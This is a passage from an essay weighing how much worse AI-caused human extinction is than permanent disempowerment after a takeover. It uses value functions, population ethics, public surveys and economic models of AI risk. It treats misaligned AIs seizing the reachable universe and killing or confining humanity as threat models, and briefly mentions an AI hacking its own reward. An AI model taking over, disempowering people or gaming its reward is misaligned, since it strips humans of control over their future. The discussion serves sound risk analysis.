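In *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, Vladimir Nesov argues that the present course of AI development will probably leave most people's descendants living well but owning almost nothing. Like Greenblatt, he starts from the premise that keeping humans alive would take very few resources. He also thinks AIs trained on human writing may care about us roughly as much as we would care about an existing civilisation of intelligent octopuses. We wouldn't let the octopuses die out if saving them were safe and took almost no resources, but we wouldn't give them most of the galaxies either.

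Nesov doesn't expect the AIs to treat humans as farmers treat animals. Farm animals suffer because people profit from processes that hurt them, whereas advanced AIs would have no use for humans and so nothing to gain from their suffering. Humans could have the best life that a superintelligence could arrange with whatever resources they received. But no human could ever become as capable as the strongest AIs without far more matter and energy, and a small share of resources would run out sooner in the very distant future.

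In the discussion under the post, he gave about 20% to extinction, 2% to humanity getting a significant part of the cosmic endowment, and perhaps 1% to futures that distort human life in ways people would reject, which leaves about 77% for permanent disempowerment. He later put extinction at 15–30% and permanent disempowerment at about 90% of the rest, or 63–77% of all outcomes.

These numbers aren't directly comparable with Greenblatt's. Greenblatt assumes that a takeover has happened, while Nesov includes futures in which humans gradually hand over control to AIs that are more or less aligned. They also count extinction differently. Nesov allows that an AI might let everyone die and later recreate humanity from genetic data and internet archives, which he would regard as preserving the future of humanity. Greenblatt would call that extinction, because the new humans would not descend from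 the people who died.

Nesov has also suggested judging disempowerment by whether each person ends up with at least one star, or the equivalent in computing power. This is a low standard for the species as a whole. One star for each of 8 billion people is only a sixth of the stars in an average galaxy, so everyone could meet it while humanity held less than a hundred-billionth of the total.

Some critics doubt that AIs would fall in the narrow range where they care enough about humans to keep them alive but not enough to share real power with them. One critic calls this a knife's edge and expects either extinction or something close to utopia. Nesov replies that AIs seem to be turning into strange artificial humans, who would care about us much as people care about one another. He thinks that is enough for AIs to keep us alive, but not enough for them to give up even 1% of the future because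 we were here first.

Others point out that people have often destroyed indigenous peoples and endangered species without much wanting to. Nesov answers that humanity as a whole would be an unusually prominent cause for an AI to support, and would take a far smaller share of the AI's resources than most causes people neglect would take of theirs. He concedes that the argument fails if AIs don't care about humans at all.

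The supposed knife's edge is very wide in terms of resources. About 34 powers of ten separate the energy needed to keep 8 billion bodies running from 1% of the reachable universe. An AI could give us ten billion times more than one that leaves us the Earth, and we would still have only a few stars. But the range of AI preferences that would lead to any of these outcomes could still be narrow, and neither Nesov nor his critics have a way to measure it.

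## How do the two losses compare when all reachable resources count?

An AI that left humans an average galaxy would give them about 10²⁰ times as many resources as one that left them the Earth. How much this reduces the loss depends on how quickly, if at all, the value of extra resources declines.

### The loss on a linear view

Let v_H be the value of what humans do with one unit of resources, and v_A the value of what misaligned AIs do with it. If humans control all the resources, R, the total value is R × v_H. If humans control a share s and the AIs control the rest, it is

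R × [s × v_H + (1 − s) × v_A].

The loss from the takeover is the difference between the two:

L = R × (1 − s) × (v_H − v_A).

If everyone dies, s is zero and the loss is R × (v_H − v_A). As long as v_H is greater than v_A, we can divide one loss by the other:

loss from partial survival ÷ loss from extinction = 1 − s.

R, v_H and v_A all cancel, so the ratio of the two losses is the same whether 2 billion or 20 billion galaxies are within reach, and whether the AIs would do something worthless with them or something half as good as humans would. R still determines the absolute size of both losses.

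A takeover leaves humans with at most about 1% of the resources, so partial survival loses at least 99% as much as extinction. To halve the loss, humans would have to keep half of all resources, and that outcome would not be a takeover. On a linear view, every takeover passes Greaves's test for an existential catastrophe, even if nobody dies.

The formula assumes that R is the same whether or not the AIs spare humans, which isn't quite true. If the AIs waited a year to spare them, the resources put out of reach would be about 4 × 10²⁰ times what people who kept the Earth would hold. If the AIs' use of resources were worth more than about 2 × 10⁻²¹ as much as human use, the delay would lose more value than the people on Earth would add, making survival slightly worse than extinction. This conclusion is hard to believe, and anyone who thinks killing people is bad for reasons besides the loss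 of future value will reject it.

### Keeping the Earth at three scopes

Suppose humans keep the Earth, while AIs take everything else in scope and do nothing of value with it. We can measure value in Earths, where one Earth is the value of what humans could do with the sunlight that reaches the planet.

If the scope is the Earth alone, s is 1. The loss from extinction is one Earth, and survivors who keep the planet lose nothing. If the scope is the solar system, the total is 2.2 billion Earths. Extinction means losing all of them, and survivors lose all but one, so the ratio of the survivors' loss to the loss from extinction is 0.99999999955. If the scope is the reachable universe, the total is 2.2 × 10³⁰ Earths, and the ratio begins with thirty nines after the decimal point.

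Survival is better than extinction by exactly one Earth in all three cases. Widening the scope adds an enormous loss that is the same whether or not people survive, so it doesn't reduce the value of the survivors' lives. One Earth is also a lot in absolute terms, since an outcome "almost as bad as extinction" can still contain the 10¹⁶ future lives that the planet could support.

### If each further planet adds less

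A logarithm is a simple way to represent diminishing returns, because multiplying a large amount of resources by ten always adds about the same amount of value. Let the value be log(1 + x), where x is the number of Earths that humans hold. Adding 1 makes the value of extinction zero.

With base-10 logarithms, the whole reachable universe is then worth 30.3 and the Earth is worth 0.30, so people who keep only the Earth lose 99% of the attainable value. They lose 69% if they keep the solar system, which is worth 9.3, and 34% if they keep an average galaxy, which is worth 20.0.

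The logarithm keeps rising for ever, though very slowly. A bounded function has a ceiling. One example is

x / (x + h),

which approaches 1 as x grows and equals one half when x = h. The number h therefore shows how many resources it takes to get halfway to the ceiling.

The table gives the percentage of attainable value that humans lose, assuming that what the AIs do has no value.

| What humans keep | Linear | Logarithmic | Bounded, halfway at one Earth | Bounded, halfway at one galaxy |
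|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (extinction) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Enough energy for 8 billion bodies | almost 100% | almost 100% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| The Earth | almost 100% | 99% | 50% | almost 100% |
| The solar system | almost 100% | 69% | almost 0% | almost 100% |
| One average galaxy | almost 100% | 34% | almost 0% | 50% |
| 1% of the reachable universe | 99% | 7% | almost 0% | almost 0% |

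Even if value has a ceiling, people left with only the Earth keep most of the attainable value only if the best attainable future is less than twice as good as a flourishing Earth. This holds whatever the shape of the function. With x / (x + h), the halfway point h must be less than one Earth for them to keep most of the value, and at most a ninth of an Earth for them to keep 90%. If h is one galaxy, 20 billion galaxies are hardly better than a hundred, but people who keep only the Earth still lose almost all the value.

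The logarithmic results depend on the choice of unit. When x is well below 1, log(1 + x) is nearly a straight line, so the unit marks roughly where returns begin to diminish. If the unit is the 100 watts that one human body uses, a civilisation that keeps only the Earth loses 67% of the value. If the unit is the output of a star, it loses almost 100%, and even a civilisation that keeps a whole star loses 99%. The choice of unit is a judgement about what matters, which can't be settled by physics.

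The size of the universe has much less effect. If only a thousandth of the reachable resources were available, the logarithmic loss for people who keep the Earth would fall from 99.0% to 98.9%.

We can make these percentages more concrete by translating them into choices between gambles, which is how *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) defines quantities of value. One future is more than twice as good as another if a 50% chance of the first, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guarantee of the second. A loss of 99% therefore means that a guaranteed flourishing Earth is exactly as good as a 1% chance that humans get everything and a 99% chance of extinction. On the logarithmic view, humans should give up a guaranteed galaxy only for a more than 66% chance of getting everything. On the linear view, they should give up the Earth for any chance of getting everything that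 is better than about one in 2 × 10³⁰.

### Arguments for linear value

The usual argument for linear value starts from individual lives. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, assumes that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, and that a life's value doesn't depend on when it occurs or whether the person already exists. If twice the resources can support twice as many equally good lives, value is linear in resources. Anyone who disagrees has to explain why equally good lives should count for less on a second planet than on the first.

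Counting lives instead of starlight hardly changes the ratio. Bostrom's 2013 paper gives cautious totals of 10³² biological lives or 10⁵² lives on computers. The 10¹⁶ lives on Earth would be only one part in 10¹⁶ of the first total, or one part in 10³⁶ of the second.

The 2013 paper also treats some futures in which people survive as comparable in seriousness to extinction. In what Bostrom calls a "flawed realization", humanity reaches the most advanced technology feasible but only ever achieves a small part of the value it could have achieved. Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean all Earth-originating intelligent life, so AIs that spread through the galaxies and used them badly could produce a flawed realization even if people were living well on Earth.

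Bostrom also quotes the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and one that kills everyone. Most people think the difference between peace and the first war is greater than the difference between the two wars. Parfit thinks the second difference is very much greater, because the survivors of the first war could continue human history for a billion years.

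Parfit's argument only partly supports the view that survival after an AI takeover is also far better than extinction. Survivors of a nuclear war might recover and eventually settle other galaxies, but permanently disempowered people never could, though they might still have the billion years on Earth that Parfit mentions. His argument therefore gives their survival great weight if we count only the Earth, but very little if we count every reachable galaxy.

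"Astronomical Waste" reaches the linear conclusion by considering how many lives the resources could support. Bostrom points out that stars are now shining on empty space and that people could have used their energy to live good lives. He calculates that each second of delay in settling the Virgo Supercluster loses more than 10¹³ potential biological lives, or about 10²⁹ if minds can run on computers. Galaxies last for billions of years, though, so never settling them would be much worse than settling them late. He therefore concludes that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years, even though the losses from delay seem to favour developing technology as fast as possible.

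Ord's estimate that it would take around 50 million years of delay to lose 1% of the reachable region supports this. Writers now often use Bostrom's phrase "astronomical waste" for the loss from a failed or flawed expansion, rather than the loss from delay. In that sense, misaligned AIs that did nothing worthwhile with the galaxies would waste them as thoroughly as extinction would, whether or not people survived on Earth.

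The argument doesn't depend on value growing in exact proportion to the number of people. Bostrom notes that part of what is good, such as diversity, might have diminishing returns, since each additional person may add less variety to a large population than to a small one. He thinks the conclusion would be similar if some other significant part of the good kept growing with the number of people.

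Suppose that the first Earth is worth 1 and that every further Earth adds a billionth as much, without limit. Control of everything is then worth about 2 × 10²¹, so people who keep only the Earth lose almost all of the value. They would keep half of it only if each further Earth added about 4.5 × 10⁻³¹ on average. Survivors therefore can't keep most of the value if it has even a very slight component that grows linearly with resources.

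Money has diminishing returns for individuals, but this doesn't rule out value being linear in resources. A civilisation with more resources could support more people instead of making the same people richer, and a second planet full of good lives could be worth as much as the first. Bostrom acknowledges that Bill Gates doesn't seem dramatically happier than many people with much less money, which suggests that nobody needs a galaxy to have a good life by present standards. But Bostrom thinks future technology could turn resources into longer lives and greater mental abilities, whose benefits may not decline sharply. A mind running on a computer, for example, could live for an amount of subjective time proportional to its resources.

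### Average welfare and the rest of the universe

Average utilitarianism, which ranks populations by their average welfare, might avoid the linear conclusion because it seems to imply that a happy Earth is as good as a billion equally happy galaxies. But Tarsney and Thomas (2020) show in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* that average utilitarianism can behave much like a linear view if there is a large background population, meaning everyone whose existence and welfare don't depend on our choices. This population includes past people and animals, and any aliens we can't affect.

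Suppose that the background population contains n individuals with average welfare z. If we add m people with welfare w, the average changes by

(w − z) × m / (m + n).

This is the same kind of bounded function as before, with n in place of h. When m is much smaller than n, doubling m nearly doubles the effect. Tarsney and Thomas prove that, in that case, average utilitarianism agrees with a view that subtracts z from each new person's welfare and adds up the results.

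If an AI takeover leaves humans the Earth, the size of the background population can determine whether the loss is tiny or nearly total. Suppose the Earth can support 10¹⁶ future lives and the reachable universe can support 10³⁵, all equally good and better than the background average. If the background is only the roughly 100 billion people who have lived so far, the loss is 0.001% of the attainable value. If the background contains 10²⁰ individuals, the loss is 99.99%.

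The larger number is quite plausible if animals count. Tarsney and Thomas note that trillions of vertebrates, and quintillions of insects and other animals, have been alive at any time in the Earth's recent history. If a trillion vertebrates were alive at any time and lived for a year on average, 10²⁰ of them would have lived over 100 million years. An average utilitarian who includes these animals should therefore agree with the linear view that keeping only the Earth is almost as bad as extinction.

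However, they could disagree about larger holdings. If the solar system could support 2 billion times as many lives as the Earth, its population would be far larger than 10²⁰, and humans who kept it would lose almost nothing. That population would be insignificant only if the background included a vast number of aliens.

### Objections based on gambles

If value is linear, some very unattractive gambles seem worth taking. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live freely and very happily, with war, environmental destruction and unnecessary suffering in the past. They compare a guarantee of this society, confined to our solar system, with a 0.001% chance of a near-best future and extinction otherwise, and on a linear view the gamble is vastly better.

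*Exceeding Expectations* (2018) mentions the worry that arguments from astronomical stakes are a form of Pascalian fanaticism. The name comes from Pascal's wager, in which even a small chance of an infinite reward in heaven outweighs every ordinary consideration. The difficulty also arises with larger probabilities. On a linear view, a 10% chance of twenty flourishing planets is better than a guarantee of one, even though the gamble carries a 90% chance of extinction.

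It isn't obvious how far this objection affects the comparison between survival and extinction. The 10¹⁶ lives on Earth are a tiny fraction of 10³⁵ lives, whatever gambles one would accept. Someone could agree that the number of good lives measures how good a future is, and still refuse to risk a good future for a small chance of a much larger one. They would accept the ratio 1 − s as a measure of the good that humans lose, but not as a guide to choices under risk. Moorhouse and MacAskill's definition rules out this position, because it measures how good a future is by the gambles worth taking for it.

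The alternative is to reject linear value and put a ceiling on how good the future could be. People who find it absurd to gamble away a common-sense utopia presumably think it already has more than half of all attainable value, which implies a very low ceiling by cosmic standards. The ceiling would also have to apply to the right quantity.

The most natural kind of ceiling applies to the value of the whole universe, but Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that this would make almost no difference. The universe is probably far larger than the part we can observe, so the lives of huge numbers of alien civilisations may already contribute to the total. Human actions would then move the total only a tiny distance along the curve, and any smooth curve is almost straight over a short enough distance. Value therefore increases approximately linearly with the resources humans use, as it can under average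 utilitarianism.

To avoid this, the ceiling would have to apply to the difference humanity makes. A flourishing planet would then add very little if humans already had a million others, but a great deal if aliens had them instead. It is hard to see why who has the other planets should matter to the people on this one. Moorhouse and MacAskill also point out that such views violate stochastic dominance, a principle that forbids choosing an option when an alternative has at least as high a chance of reaching every level of goodness and a higher chance of reaching some.

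Suffering makes low ceilings on value harder to defend. One way to count it is to add up the good and bad things separately, apply a bounded function to each total, and combine the results. Suppose that a flourishing solar system is more than halfway to the ceiling for good things, and that an equal quantity of suffering is just as far towards the limit for bad things. If humans settled every reachable star and one star system's worth of the result were bad, the future would have less than half of the attainable value. A single flourishing solar system without suffering would be better. A takeover that left humans with only that could therefore be an improvement, which is surprising for a view meant to fit common sense.

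Another method is to subtract the bad from the good before applying the bounded function, which avoids that result but has a different problem. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a million galaxies of good things balanced exactly by a million galaxies of bad things. Adding a common-sense utopia around one star would take the future from no better than extinction to having most of the attainable value. They consider this very strange, and conclude that views on which most of the value is easy to get are unlikely to be correct.

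Their criticisms seem to me less decisive than the calculation with a billionth of an Earth, because every view has implications that are hard to accept. On a linear view, we should trade a wonderful society for a 0.001% chance of something larger, which is at least as strange as the example with a million galaxies.

A ceiling on value is easier to accept if there is a reason for it, but the reason also affects how high the ceiling is. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (2017) considers the possibility that value requires contact between the parts of a civilisation, for example because it comes from knowledge they all share. Settling galaxies far outside our supercluster would then add much less, since the expansion of space would eventually cut them off. But the Virgo Supercluster alone has about 10¹³ stars on Bostrom's estimate, and the Earth receives less than 10⁻²² of their light.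 Humans who kept only the Earth would therefore lose almost everything even if nothing beyond the supercluster counted.

Value might have a lower ceiling if a life that closely resembles an earlier one adds little. It would then level off once people had lived most of the distinct kinds of good life. Nobody knows whether this would take one planet or a billion galaxies. According to the same 2017 paper, value might also grow faster than resources. If it grew with the square of resources, humans with 1% of the universe would have only 0.01% of the value, and partial survival would be even closer in value to extinction than on the linear view.

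### Five billion years on Earth

Time raises the same problem as space. In *Global Priority Setting and Existential Risk*, Beckstead asks whether humanity's flourishing in additional future periods has diminishing marginal value. He thinks the importance of preventing extinction depends heavily on the answer.

In an online exchange about whether AIs would spare humans, one participant considered a future in which people survive until the Sun dies, about 5 billion years from now. The participant recalled an estimate that life could last 10³⁶ years in this universe, and thought that dying with the Sun would lose essentially as much value as extinction.

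This is right if value is linear in time. Five billion years is 5 × 10⁻²⁷ of 10³⁶ years, so a civilisation of constant size that ended with the Sun would lose almost everything. The 10³⁶ figure is doubtful, but the conclusion would be much the same if life could last only a trillion years, since humans would still lose 99.5% of the time.

But 5 billion years is also about a million times as long as recorded history. If value grows with the logarithm of the number of centuries survived, people who survived until the Sun died would have 23% of the value of surviving for 10³⁶ years. So the claim that their fate is the same as extinction depends on a linear or nearly linear view of value, as well as on the astronomical facts.

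We can't simply multiply these figures for time by the human share of resources, s. If we measure s correctly, it already includes resources over the whole future. A civilisation with a fixed supply of energy could use it quickly or slowly, so lasting ten times as long might mean having a tenth as many people at any moment.

### Uncertainty about how value grows

Someone who is unsure whether value is linear might try to average the views. Suppose they give a 50% chance to the linear view and 50% to a bounded view on which a flourishing Earth has 80% of the attainable value.

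One method assigns extinction a value of 0 and the best feasible future a value of 1 on both the linear and bounded views. The Earth is worth almost nothing on the linear view and 0.8 on the bounded view. The average is 0.4, so a takeover that left humans the Earth would lose 60% as much value as extinction.

Another method assumes that both views assign a flourishing Earth the same value, set at 1. The best feasible future is then worth 1.25 on the bounded view and 2.2 × 10³⁰ on the linear view, so the average is about 10³⁰. People who kept only the Earth would lose almost all of that value, because the linear view dominates the average. It would still dominate if it had only a one-in-a-billion chance of being right.

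Moorhouse and MacAskill reject the method that gives both views the same best and worst points. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the universe within reach was over a billion times larger than they had thought. Someone using this method would then have had to give the linear view less than a billionth of its previous weight in choices whose effects had a known size. It seems absurd that a view on which size matters should become almost irrelevant because the universe turned out to be larger.

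They find other methods more plausible, including one that adjusts the scales so that each view has the same spread of value across possible futures. Under these methods, the gap between extinction and the best feasible future is larger on the unbounded view than on the bounded ones. But they consider all such comparisons very difficult and draw no strong conclusion. A person evenly divided between the two views could therefore put the loss from keeping only the Earth at 60% of the loss from extinction, or at nearly 100%, depending on how that person compares the scales.

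## Why might extinction still be far worse than survival with almost nothing?

On a linear view, nearly all of the loss from a takeover consists of good lives in other galaxies that never begin, and whether the 8.2 billion people alive today survive hardly affects the total. Many people would reject this view, because they think that killing someone is a terrible loss and that leaving a distant planet empty is a small loss or none. If they are right, extinction would be far worse than surviving a takeover with almost nothing.

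### Outcomes that are worse for nobody

One way to defend this position is to appeal to person-affecting ethics, according to which an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone. In *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, Parfit (2017) imagines that people discover how to live for a thousand years, but in a way that leaves them unable to have children. Everyone chooses the long life, and human history ends when they die. This is worse for nobody, so anyone who accepts the strict person-affecting principle must conclude that nothing bad has happened.

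The same reasoning applies to empty galaxies. If misaligned AIs take them, the people who would have lived there never exist, so the takeover isn't worse for those people. But anyone the AIs kill loses the rest of their life.

The strict principle also has the strange implication that permanent disempowerment would harm only the first few generations of survivors, as long as later people's lives are worth living. If the AIs confined humans to the Earth for ever, this would change who meets whom and when they have children. After a few generations, everyone on Earth would be someone who would never have been born without the takeover, so the takeover would not have been worse for them.

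Parfit thinks cases of this kind refute the principle, and calls the difficulty the Non-Identity Problem. In his example, a woman named Clare can conceive a child now who will die of a disease at forty, or wait two months and conceive a different child who will live to eighty. Most people think she should wait. But if she doesn't, her child has no complaint, because the child's life is worth living and the child would never have existed if she had waited. In a larger example, a community chooses a cheap energy policy that kills many people centuries later. None of those people would have existed under the safer policy.

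Some philosophers accept part of the strict view anyway. David Boonin agrees that such choices make things go worse, but denies that they are wrong. Others think we have some reason to avoid these effects, though a weaker reason than if the effects were worse for particular people. Parfit, however, thinks it makes no difference whether anyone in particular is worse off.

However, the Non-Identity Problem doesn't show that empty galaxies are a loss. Clare will have one child either way, whereas settling the galaxies would change how many people ever exist. Parfit accepts that we may doubt whether extra happy people make the world better, even if we are sure those who exist should have better lives. Someone with this view would care how well people on Earth lived after a takeover, including people not yet born, but be indifferent to the empty galaxies. Parfit himself believes that having no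 future people would probably be very much worse, given what they could achieve here and elsewhere in the galaxy.

A person can also give little weight to distant galaxies without accepting person-affecting ethics. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) considers the view that extra people add value only up to some limit in any one period, and that ten billion people living well are enough to reach it. On this view, keeping only the Earth would be far better than extinction, because extinction would lose the value of every later century, while other galaxies would add nothing in any century when the Earth was full.

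Parfit finds a problem when he adds suffering, whose badness he thinks has no such limit. Suppose one person in every ten billion has an illness that makes life not worth living. If enough people live in the same century, the suffering outweighs the limited good and the world is worse than an empty one, but if the same people are spread across different centuries, the result is very good. Parfit calls this the Absurd Conclusion and can't believe it.

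### Going extinct and being extinct

Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, distinguishes the process of going extinct from the condition of being extinct. Nearly everyone agrees that the process is bad if it causes suffering or cuts lives short. They disagree about whether it is also bad that no people exist afterwards.

Equivalence views hold that extinction is exactly as bad as the process that causes it. Torres holds a qualified version of this view. A superintelligence that violently killed more than 8 billion people would cause the worst possible catastrophe, because no other could have as many victims. Knowing that everything was ending might also cause a despair that ordinary disasters don't. But if the superintelligence used good arguments to persuade everyone not to have children, and the species died out over 120 years, nothing bad would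 have happened on these views. If it killed everyone instantly and painlessly, how bad that was would depend on whether death harms the person who dies, which followers of Epicurus deny.

On further-loss views, the absence of people is also bad, so even voluntary extinction would be a tragedy. Many who hold such views think the loss of future generations matters far more than the killing.

Pro-extinctionists think it would be better if humans no longer existed, because life contains so much suffering or because humans do so much damage to other living things. Most of them still oppose killing. They would regard a violent extinction as terrible while it happened, but still think the world better off afterwards. The philosopher David Benatar, for example, approves of extinction only if it happens because people stop having children.

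Torres doesn't discuss survivors without power, but we can extend the classification to them. On an equivalence view, a takeover that kills nobody and leaves people comfortable is hardly a catastrophe. On a pro-extinctionist view, survival prolongs the harm, so a takeover that people survive could be worse in the long run than painless extinction.

Further-loss views differ on how much it matters whether humans keep the Earth. For someone who wants as many happy people as possible, nearly everything is lost either way. But Torres also mentions people who would mourn the loss of art, science, friendship, the memory of the dead, or the only beings able to act for moral reasons. Humans who kept the Earth could preserve all of these, so on these views survival on one planet would be enough to prevent most of the loss.

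### Peace and two wars

Parfit compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills everyone. How much worse the second war is than the first depends on whether we count only the deaths or also the loss of humanity's future. With 8.2 billion people, the first war would leave 82 million alive. If only deaths matter, the difference between peace and the first war is 99 times the difference between the two wars.

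Parfit considers the gap between the two wars much greater than the gap between peace and the smaller war, but this requires the survivors to have a good chance of recovery. Let F be the value of the long future humanity would have in peacetime, and r the probability that survivors of the smaller war recover it. Suppose F is so large that the deaths are negligible by comparison, and the future is worth little without recovery. The smaller war then reduces the expected value of the future by (1 − r) × F compared with peace, and the larger war reduces it by a further r × F. The gap between the wars is greater only if r is more than one half. It is nine times as great if r is 90%, but only a ninth as great if r is 10%.

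Survivors of an AI takeover might have almost no chance of recovering because, unlike survivors of a nuclear war, they would face a far stronger opponent in control of the resources they need. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, assume that a takeover is irreversible because AI capabilities would grow so much faster than human ones. They do consider an AI that stops working, perhaps because it has altered itself to receive its reward without doing anything. Humans might then be able to rebuild, though possibly from primitive technology.

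If we replace the smaller war with a permanent takeover that kills nobody, people on each side have to reverse their answers. On a linear view, the gap between peace and the takeover is at least 99 times the gap between the takeover and extinction, because humans keep at most 1% of the resources. If only deaths matter, the takeover is no worse than peace, and extinction adds 8.2 billion deaths. So someone who agreed with Parfit about the wars because of the size of the future would think extinction adds relatively little to the loss from a takeover, while someone who disagreed with him because the larger war kills so few extra people would think all of the loss comes from extinction.

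### What members of the public think

Parfit expected most people to think the difference between peace and a war that kills 99% of people is greater than the difference between that war and one that kills everyone. Schubert, Caviola and Faber tested this in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019) with members of the British and American public and students at Oxford. They replaced the smaller war with a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, to make recovery more plausible, and didn't mention nuclear war.

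Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Those who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst then judged which difference was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80% dying or the one between 80% and everyone dying. The researchers counted participants who chose the second as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

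Each participant answered one randomly assigned version of the question. One version was about zebras, and another was about a catastrophe that makes people sterile instead of killing them. A third included a reminder to consider the long-term consequences. In the "utopia" version, humanity goes on to have a very long and much better future unless everyone dies. The table gives the percentage who found extinction uniquely bad, among those who gave the expected ranking.

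| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic question | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | Not tested |
| Sterilisation | 47% | 29% | Not tested |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | Not tested |
| Utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% |

The British sample had 1,251 people, the American sample 855 and the student sample 196. All the increases over the basic question were statistically significant except the one for sterilisation in the American sample. Schubert and colleagues also surveyed 71 people who considered reducing existential risk their most important cause. Of those who gave the expected ranking, 86% found extinction uniquely bad on the basic question and 95% did in the utopia version.

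The researchers conclude that people focus on the victims and neglect the long term unless reminded of it. They suggest that people might agree with Parfit more often if they thought harder, since participants who did better on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. But in the utopia version, the researchers also tell participants that the survivors recover and the future is wonderful, and both are in doubt after a takeover. They didn't ask about survivors who could never recover. People who focus on victims might find extinction much worse than a takeover that spares nearly everyone, but the experiments don't test this.

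Some evidence also suggests that people care about more than the victims. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, found that about 70% of participants in both the United States and China thought extinction within the next hundred years would be bad, while 7% in the United States and 9% in China thought it would be good. The reasons participants endorsed most strongly included the pain of those dying, the loss of all human progress and a duty to protect future generations. Some of these reasons concern losses beyond the deaths themselves, but they don't obviously depend on reaching other galaxies. In a separate survey, Schubert and colleagues asked Americans whether the world gets better if a happy person comes into existence. The average answer was 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7, close to neutral.

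### Adding present deaths to the loss

The formula for the loss on a linear view leaves out how bad it is to kill people. To include this, let D be the number of people who die in the takeover, and d the badness of each death apart from its effect on the long-term future. The loss becomes

L = D × d + R × (1 − s) × (v_H − v_A).

Extinction is then worse than partial survival by

(8.2 billion − D) × d + s × R × (v_H − v_A).

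The difference between extinction and survival with almost nothing has two parts. The first is how bad it would be for the survivors to die, and the second is how much better it is for humans, rather than AIs, to use the survivors' share of resources.

If an AI takeover would kill half of all people on average, as Greenblatt guesses, it would cause 4.1 billion deaths. Certain extinction would double that loss on a view that counts only present deaths. On that view, turning certain extinction into a takeover that kills half of humanity would do as much good as preventing that takeover.

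On the linear view, the extra deaths are a negligible part of the loss. Suppose that the reachable universe could support 10³⁵ future lives, that the AIs do nothing of value, and that a death counts as much as one missing future life. The extra 4.1 billion deaths are then about 4 × 10⁻²⁶ of the total loss. Present deaths would make up more than half of the loss from extinction only if each one counted for more than 1.2 × 10²⁵ missing lives. Even if killing a person were a thousand times worse than failing to create one, present deaths would still be a negligible part of the loss.

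Future lives don't automatically outweigh present ones, even if we consider only the Earth. The Earth could support 10¹⁶ future lives, or over a million for each person alive now. If future lives count equally, the survivors' descendants are the main reason to prefer survival on Earth to extinction, but the survivors themselves matter more if they have few descendants. For example, a reserve of 10,000 people that lasted a million years would contain only about 100 million lives of a hundred years each, far fewer than the 4.1 billion extra deaths.

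If we count only the deaths of people alive today, a takeover that killed 90% of people on average, rather than 25%, would cause 5.3 billion more deaths, a loss 3.6 times as great. Greenblatt of Redwood Research could still be right that such differences shouldn't much change what people do, if preventing a takeover was already the best way for them to save lives.

### Acting without knowing which view is right

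Suppose someone gives a 60% chance to the view that only present deaths matter and a 40% chance to the linear view. They believe there is a 20% chance of a takeover that would kill everyone, and they can fund one of two projects. A prevention project would reduce the chance of takeover to 19%. A survival project would leave the chance at 20% but ensure that half of humanity survived a takeover and kept the Earth.

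If only present deaths matter, prevention saves 82 million lives on average, and the survival project saves 820 million. But on the linear view, prevention adds an average of 10³³ future lives, and the survival project adds only about 2 × 10¹⁵.

One approach, which philosophers call "My Favourite Theory", is to act on whichever view seems most likely to be true. This person would then fund the survival project. But the approach ignores how much is at stake on each view, and its result can depend on how we divide the views. If we split the 60% equally among three slightly different theories about why only present deaths matter, the linear view becomes the most likely. The person would then have to switch to prevention, even though all three theories favour the survival project.

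Another approach is to maximise expected choiceworthiness. The person works out how good each project is on each view, multiplies by the probability of that view, and adds the results. If saving one life is worth the same as adding one future life, prevention scores much higher, because the linear view contributes most of the total.

The answer changes if we treat the gap between no takeover and extinction as equally large on both views. Prevention then closes 1% of the gap on either view. The survival project closes 10% of it if only present deaths matter and almost none on the linear view. Its average is 6%, so it is the better project. Moorhouse and MacAskill reject this kind of scaling, so the choice of project again depends on how we compare the two views.

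The uncertainty matters less if AI takes over either way and the only question is whether humans survive. Both views favour survival, so both approaches do too.

### How economists value the outcomes

Economists usually give later benefits less weight. Growiec and Prettner mainly use a discount rate of 3% a year, which gives a benefit a thousand years away a weight of about 10⁻¹³. Reaching another large galaxy would take millions of years, so distant galaxies count for essentially nothing, even at 0.2% a year, the lowest rate they consider.

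They ask how much risk an imaginary planner acting for all of humanity should accept to develop AI that does every valuable task better than people. They use "takeover" more broadly than Greenblatt does, to include an AI that rules for humans' benefit. In their main example, such an AI makes consumption grow by 30% a year, compared with 1.75% without a takeover. If the AI is misaligned, everyone dies at once and welfare falls to zero.

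How much extinction risk a planner should accept depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If value grows with the logarithm of consumption, C, the planner should accept up to a 45% chance of extinction. If value follows 1 − 1/C, which can never exceed 1, the limit is only about 0.001%, because people are already close to the maximum. Even in the logarithmic case, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction.

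The acceptable risk in the bounded case is very low partly because people start with such high consumption. The published results imply that they begin with about 47,000 times the consumption at which life has zero value in the model. If they began with only 100 times the zero-value level, the acceptable risk would be about 0.5%.

Growiec and Prettner define "doom" as either extinction or permanent disempowerment, but these calculations treat all misaligned outcomes as immediate extinction. Under their formulas, extinction and disempowerment can have very different values. Suppose survivors kept today's level of consumption for ever. Compared with life under a benevolent AI, their loss would be 48% of the loss from extinction if value is logarithmic in consumption, and only about 0.002% if it is bounded. The formulas include only consumption, so people who also value freedom and self-government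 would put the survivors' loss higher.

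## How does the loss depend on what humans and AIs would do with the universe?

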